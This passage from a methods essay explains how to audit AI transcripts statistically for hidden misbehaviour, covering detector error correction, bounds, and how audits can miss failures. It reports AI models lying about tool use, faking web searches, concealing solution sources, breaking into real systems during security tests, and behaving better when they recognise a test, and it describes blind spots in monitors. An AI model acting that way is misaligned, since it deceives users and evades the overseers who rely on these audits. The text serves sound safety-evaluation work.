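Egami and Shin first tested DMM on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements, where the errors were conditionally independent by construction. They estimated a regression coefficient, with a true value of 1.314, comparing the tone of advertisements on Facebook and television. With three tools, the majority vote was off by 0.186 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.8% of the time. DMM was off by 0.002, and its intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. Even with 15 tools, the majority vote's intervals contained the true value only 54% of the time.

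A second test used labels that GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 had actually assigned to 1,412 online complaints in China. It estimated how an accusation of wrongdoing against prefecture-level officials affects whether officials report the complaint upward. Expert labels for every complaint gave a coefficient of −1.04. The three models' labels, used one at a time, gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39. DMM gave −0.84 without any expert labels, and design-based supervised learning gave −1.28 with 500 expert labels.

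When Egami and Shin resampled the complaints, DMM's 95% intervals contained the expert-label result 86% of the time, compared with 98% for design-based supervised learning and 15% to 57% for the single models. DMM did much better than the single models but fell short of 95%. The three tools' errors may not have been quite independent, although chance in this one set of complaints could also explain the shortfall. Two of the tools were GPT models, which is not the mix Egami and Shin recommend.

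They suggest grouping related tools, for example all GPT judges in one group and all Claude judges in another. Errors can then be related within a group, but the method needs at least three groups that are independent of one another. Frontier judges from different companies share many errors, so grouping by company may not be enough. A text-reading judge, a probe and a person who reads without seeing the tools' verdicts would be a more convincing trio, even if the person is less accurate than the judge. But such different tools may also measure different things, as Young's three faithfulness classifiers may have done.

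### Testing the assumption

Four tools give 15 free numbers and the latent class model has nine unknowns, so the auditor can use the six spare numbers to check the model's fit. The auditor can also run DMM on different sets of three tools and compare the results. A clear mismatch is evidence against the assumptions, but they may be false even when the match is good, because all the tools may miss the same cases.

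A small labelled sample tests more directly whether the judges' errors are independent. Among 200 transcripts known to be clean, two judges with 90% specificity should both wrongly flag the same transcript about twice if their errors are independent. If the second judge copies the first half the time, the expected number is 11, which is easy to tell from two. Shared misses are harder to detect. With 20 transcripts known to contain concealment and a sensitivity of 80%, the expected number of shared misses is 0.8 if errors are independent and 2.4 with the same copying, and chance could easily hide that difference.

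If the labelled transcripts are a random sample, the auditor can also use them for tuned PPI or design-based supervised learning, neither of which needs independent errors. Egami and Shin recommend collecting some labels whenever independence is in serious doubt. They also show how to use DMM's output as the prediction and then correct it with the labels, which makes the result valid while still letting DMM improve its precision where it can.

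### Bounds when independence fails

An auditor who can't justify assuming independence can report a range of prevalences instead of a single estimate. The simplest way is to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula across plausible error rates. Suppose a detector flags 17% of transcripts, its sensitivity is between 70% and 90%, and its specificity is between 88% and 92%. The lowest prevalence, 6.4%, comes from the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity, and the highest, 14.5%, comes from the lowest sensitivity and highest specificity.

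Often the auditor can defend only minimum values. If the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, Chen and colleagues show that the prevalence lies between

(flagged share + b − 1) / b and flagged share / a,

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by that limit. With minimums of 70% and 85%, the range for the same detector is 2.4% to 24.3%. This holds however the tool's errors relate to those of other tools.

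With several tools, the auditor calculates a range for each and keeps the overlap. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 texts, of which experts judged 65% toxic. GPT-4's verdicts and measured error rates gave a range of 49.7% to 70.7% for the toxic share. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 gave wider ranges that contained this one, so adding them did not narrow the result. Recording only how many models flagged each text, and not which ones, widened the range to between 34.8% and 73.1%. Auditors should therefore store every tool's verdict separately.

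Setting the minimum error rates still usually requires trusted labels from this audit or a comparable one. Chen and colleagues recommend using the lower confidence limits of the measured rates as the minimums, which widened the range for the toxic texts to between 46.8% and 74.4%. They also prove that some such restriction on the error rates is necessary, because any method that guaranteed 95% intervals without one would have to return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

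### Agreement on the property or on the method

Two tools may agree because they respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as length. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It is a table of correlations between measurements of at least two properties, with each property measured by at least two methods.

For example, an auditor could have a judge and a probe each score transcripts for concealment and for flattery. These correlations are invented:

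| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Concealment by the judge, concealment by the probe | 0.40 |
| Concealment by the judge, flattery by the judge | 0.70 |
| Concealment by the judge, flattery by the probe | 0.35 |

The 0.40 correlation between the two concealment scores is weaker support for them than it looks. The judge's concealment score is almost as closely related to the probe's flattery score, so little of the agreement is specific to concealment. The judge's own concealment and flattery scores correlate at 0.70, which suggests that the judge mostly records a general impression of each transcript, unless models that conceal things really do flatter more. If the tools were measuring concealment well, the correlation between their concealment scores would be clearly the highest of the three.

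Contreras collected data of this kind, with five traits and three methods. Averaged over the traits, human and judge ratings of the same trait correlated at 0.51, but self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.09. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Two judges that relied so heavily on word count would agree closely with each other, regardless of how people rated the same answers.

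The check works only if the methods are independent. Developers often train probes on labels from a judge, and such a probe can learn the judge's mistakes along with the property it is meant to detect. If it does, its agreement with that judge is weak evidence that either tool is right.

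## Turning a corrected estimate into a conclusion about alignment

Suppose an auditor runs a detector on 10,000 transcripts and it flags none of them. If the long-run flagged rate is q, the chance of no flags in n independent transcripts is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n (the rule of three), so the 95% upper limit on the flagged rate is about 0.03%. This limit on flags does not by itself limit how often the model misbehaves.

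The detector flags at least sensitivity × prevalence of all transcripts, so the upper limit on the behaviour itself is

prevalence ≤ 3 / (n × sensitivity).

Specificity doesn't appear in the formula, because false alarms could only have added flags.

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on prevalence after no flags in 10,000 transcripts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 3% |
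| Unknown | No useful limit |

If the sensitivity comes from a small validation sample, the auditor should use its lower confidence limit. A detector that caught 12 of 15 known cases has a lower limit of about 55%, which puts the upper limit on the prevalence at 0.055%. If nobody has tested the detector on the behaviour that matters, its sensitivity could be close to zero. Detectors usually haven't been tested on strategic deception, because trusted labels for it are hard to get.

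### Silent detectors

*Catching One in Five* measured what an automatic check missed when it passed or failed test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. On part of that batch, the check had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%.

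If the judge fails none of 100 conversations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of failing verdicts at about 3%. The rate of defective conversations can be higher, though the two are easily confused. Two people independently read 80 of the study's conversations without seeing the judge's output, and one found defects in 9 (11%) and the other in 15 (19%).

The language model behind the check had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order, and the model scored 113 of those as problems of "brand voice". The only categories on its scoring form were intent, brand voice and personalisation. The pass-or-fail verdict did not depend on the scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

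Sensitivity therefore has to cover every step from the transcript to the reported verdict. An auditor who tested only the model's notes could have measured a fairly high sensitivity and then wrongly used it to interpret the count of zero. A better positive control is to plant a known failure in a transcript and check whether it appears in the audit's final count.

A search can also miss failures because it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The search used to collect those transcripts had missed some, including one that contained the fourth incident.

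Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but dividing 3 by 481 million would still give a meaninglessly small limit. Finding all four known incidents is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, even if the four are typical of any that remain. They may not be typical, because all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

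### A zero with a stated threshold

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) based a quantitative claim on a search for unknown misbehaviour. Their method takes real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Language-model graders then label the responses for known types of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new types.

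Before examining the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that no new type of misalignment would occur in 0.00286% or more of responses (about 1 in 35,000). They tested this on about 700,000 real conversations after the model's release. At that rate, a type would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They allowed for up to ten unknown types, so the chance that any type above the threshold would appear fewer than 10 times is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. The audit found no new type, as predicted.

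The argument assumes perfect recall, meaning that the audit recognises every new type that appears at least ten times. Recall could fall short in two ways, with very different consequences.

If the audit detects only some occurrences of each type, the threshold rises in inverse proportion to the fraction detected. For example, if the audit detects one occurrence in five and needs ten detected occurrences to report a type, the threshold becomes 0.00286%/0.2, or 0.0143%, which makes the claim weaker but still useful at about 1 in 7,000 responses.

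If the audit cannot recognise some types of problem, no threshold is sufficient. An audit with an 80% chance of recognising a given type has a 20% chance of missing it however many conversations it covers, even if that type occurs in 1% of responses. The ordering agent's scoring form had this kind of fault because it had no category for the most common problems.

There is little evidence on recall. A behaviour called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, had appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit found this behaviour in a simulation that the researchers ran afterwards. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, since it is based on one fairly common behaviour. Statistically, one success in one attempt is compatible with recall as low as 5%.

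Even with perfect recall, an audit would probably miss very rare catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The auditor would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The result also applies only to the sampled traffic, which excluded business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files.

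### How well the forecasts did

The same study forecast the rates of 20 known types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Among types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, forecasts for three releases got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. These three types show how much the quality varied, with rates per 100,000 responses:

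| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

The first forecast was an accurate warning. The second was falsely reassuring, because it predicted a steep fall in a behaviour that then tripled. The third was a false alarm about a behaviour that hardly changed. Williams and colleagues attribute the error in the calculator hacking forecast mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

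A forecast that matches the rate measured after release doesn't show that the graders are accurate, because the same graders produced both numbers. If they missed 80% of cases before and after release, the two numbers could match perfectly and both be far too low. A specificity of 99.99% would produce 10 false flags per 100,000 responses. The graders flagged extremism only 4.6 times per 100,000, so their specificity for extremism must be higher than 99.99%.

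### Weighing the two mistakes

False reassurance and false alarms rarely cost the same. Clearing a model that sabotages its users' work could do lasting damage, while holding back a sound model might cost a few weeks and some wasted investigation. If p is the probability that the misbehaviour exceeds an acceptable limit, the expected cost of clearing the model is p × the cost of false reassurance. The expected cost of holding it back is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the model is therefore the better choice only if

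p < cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of false reassurance).

If false reassurance is as harmful as a false alarm, the auditor should clear the model if p, the probability that it is misaligned, is below 50%. If false reassurance is 20 times as harmful, p has to be below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

In the earlier audit of 10,000 reasoning traces, 600 trusted labels and tuned PPI gave a prevalence of about 2.4%, with an interval from 1.2% to 3.5%. If the acceptable limit is 3%, a Bayesian reading of that interval with a flat prior gives a probability of about 13% that the true rate is above the limit. The model then passes if wrongly passing it is as bad as wrongly failing it, but fails if wrongly passing it is 20 times as bad.

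Failing this test doesn't show that the model is over the limit, since the estimate is still below it. The auditor could report that the evidence is insufficient and read more traces. With about 1,300 labels instead of 600, the model would pass if the estimate stayed the same.

The choice of cut-off for individual traces also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a strict cut-off has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, while a looser one has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. If 263 of the 10,000 traces contain concealment, the looser cut-off catches about 39 more of them and raises about 1,070 more false alarms. It is worth using if missing a case is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm. The looser cut-off may be reasonable when a person reviews every flag, but not when a flag automatically shuts down the agent.

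The auditor should set the acceptable limit and the cost ratio before seeing the estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a related objection in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which was that Anthropic had not given even a rough idea of how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with dangerous goals. Without such a criterion, people can interpret almost any rate as reassuring.

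### Accepting a conclusion while doubting the tools

An audit can correctly conclude that a risk is low even if its methods would have missed a higher one. METR's reviewers made roughly this judgement about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

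Their position is consistent, as a small calculation shows. Let p be the probability of dangerous misalignment before an assessment, and s the chance that the assessment would reveal it. If an aligned model always passes, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p is 5%. A clean result lowers it to 0.5% if s is 90%, but only to 4.0% if s is 20%. In the second case the assessment provides almost no evidence, so any confidence that the risk is low has to come from elsewhere.

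A model's limited capability can provide that confidence, because a misaligned model is less dangerous if it can't carry out a complicated plan in secret. But this reason weakens as models improve. An insensitive assessment could give the same clean result for a much more capable successor, even though the conclusion would no longer be justified.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The review is therefore an expert judgement on the company's argument, not a measurement of s.

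There is some evidence about s. In the earlier review, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR also agreed that the risk was very low, and again disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. It pointed to minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed. Each of these known positives is more informative about the assessment's sensitivity than any number of clean results. But they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many such behaviours there were to find.

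METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence against conspicuous failures but weaker evidence against quiet sabotage, because the sensitivity of public use as a detector is also unknown, and probably low for behaviour that a model tries to hide.

The other concern in that review was evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated deployments looked much more like real use. An auditor who has only traditional tests should limit the conclusion to behaviour under test conditions.

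The conclusion should also specify what is low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Simply calling the models "safe" would have hidden this disagreement.

### A report for one audit

A report should include corrections to the analysis along with the results. Williams and colleagues found two errors in their registered numbers after seeing the outcomes, and both had favoured their method. One was a previous rate entered as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000. They published both the original and the corrected results, so readers can see that the p-value for one comparison rose from 0.006 to 0.047.

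The table below shows the hypothetical audit of 10,000 traces. The acceptable limit is now 4%, and false reassurance is still 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of the model's coding runs last month in which the final message hides where the solution came from, whatever the model intended |
| Cases | 10,000 runs drawn at random from internal use; runs with attached files excluded |
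| Tool version | One dated version of the judge model, third version of the prompt, cut-off of 6 out of 10, all fixed before the audit |
| Validation sample | 600 of the same month's runs, drawn at random and labelled by two readers who did not see the judge's verdicts |
| Sensitivity | 80% (12 of 15; 95% interval 55% to 93%) |
| Specificity | 95.4% (558 of 585; 95% interval 93.4% to 96.8%) |
| Raw estimate | 6.0% flagged |
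| Corrected estimate | 2.4% (95% interval 1.2% to 3.5%), by tuned PPI |
| Decision rule | Clear the model if the probability that the rate exceeds 4% is below 4.8% |
| Result | Probability of about 0.2%, so the model passes |
| Sensitivity analysis | If the readers missed a fifth of the concealment, the estimate is 2.9% and the probability is about 7%, so the model fails |
| Severe cases (tampering with logs to hide the source) | No flags in 10,000 runs, but the judge's sensitivity is unknown; none in the 600 runs that people read, so at most 0.5% if the readers would have noticed every case |
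| Claim allowed | "In last month's internal coding runs without attachments, the model concealed the source of its solution less than 4% of the time, provided that our readers catch at least 83% of such cases." |

The verdict changes if the readers catch less than 83% of the concealment. If they catch a share r of it and never see it where it is absent, the auditor must divide both the estimate and its standard error by r. At r = 0.83, the probability that the rate exceeds 4% reaches the 4.8% that the decision rule allows. The auditor can test whether the readers catch that share by planting known cases among the runs they label. For severe cases, only the 600 runs that people read give a usable limit, although the judge examined almost 17 times as many.
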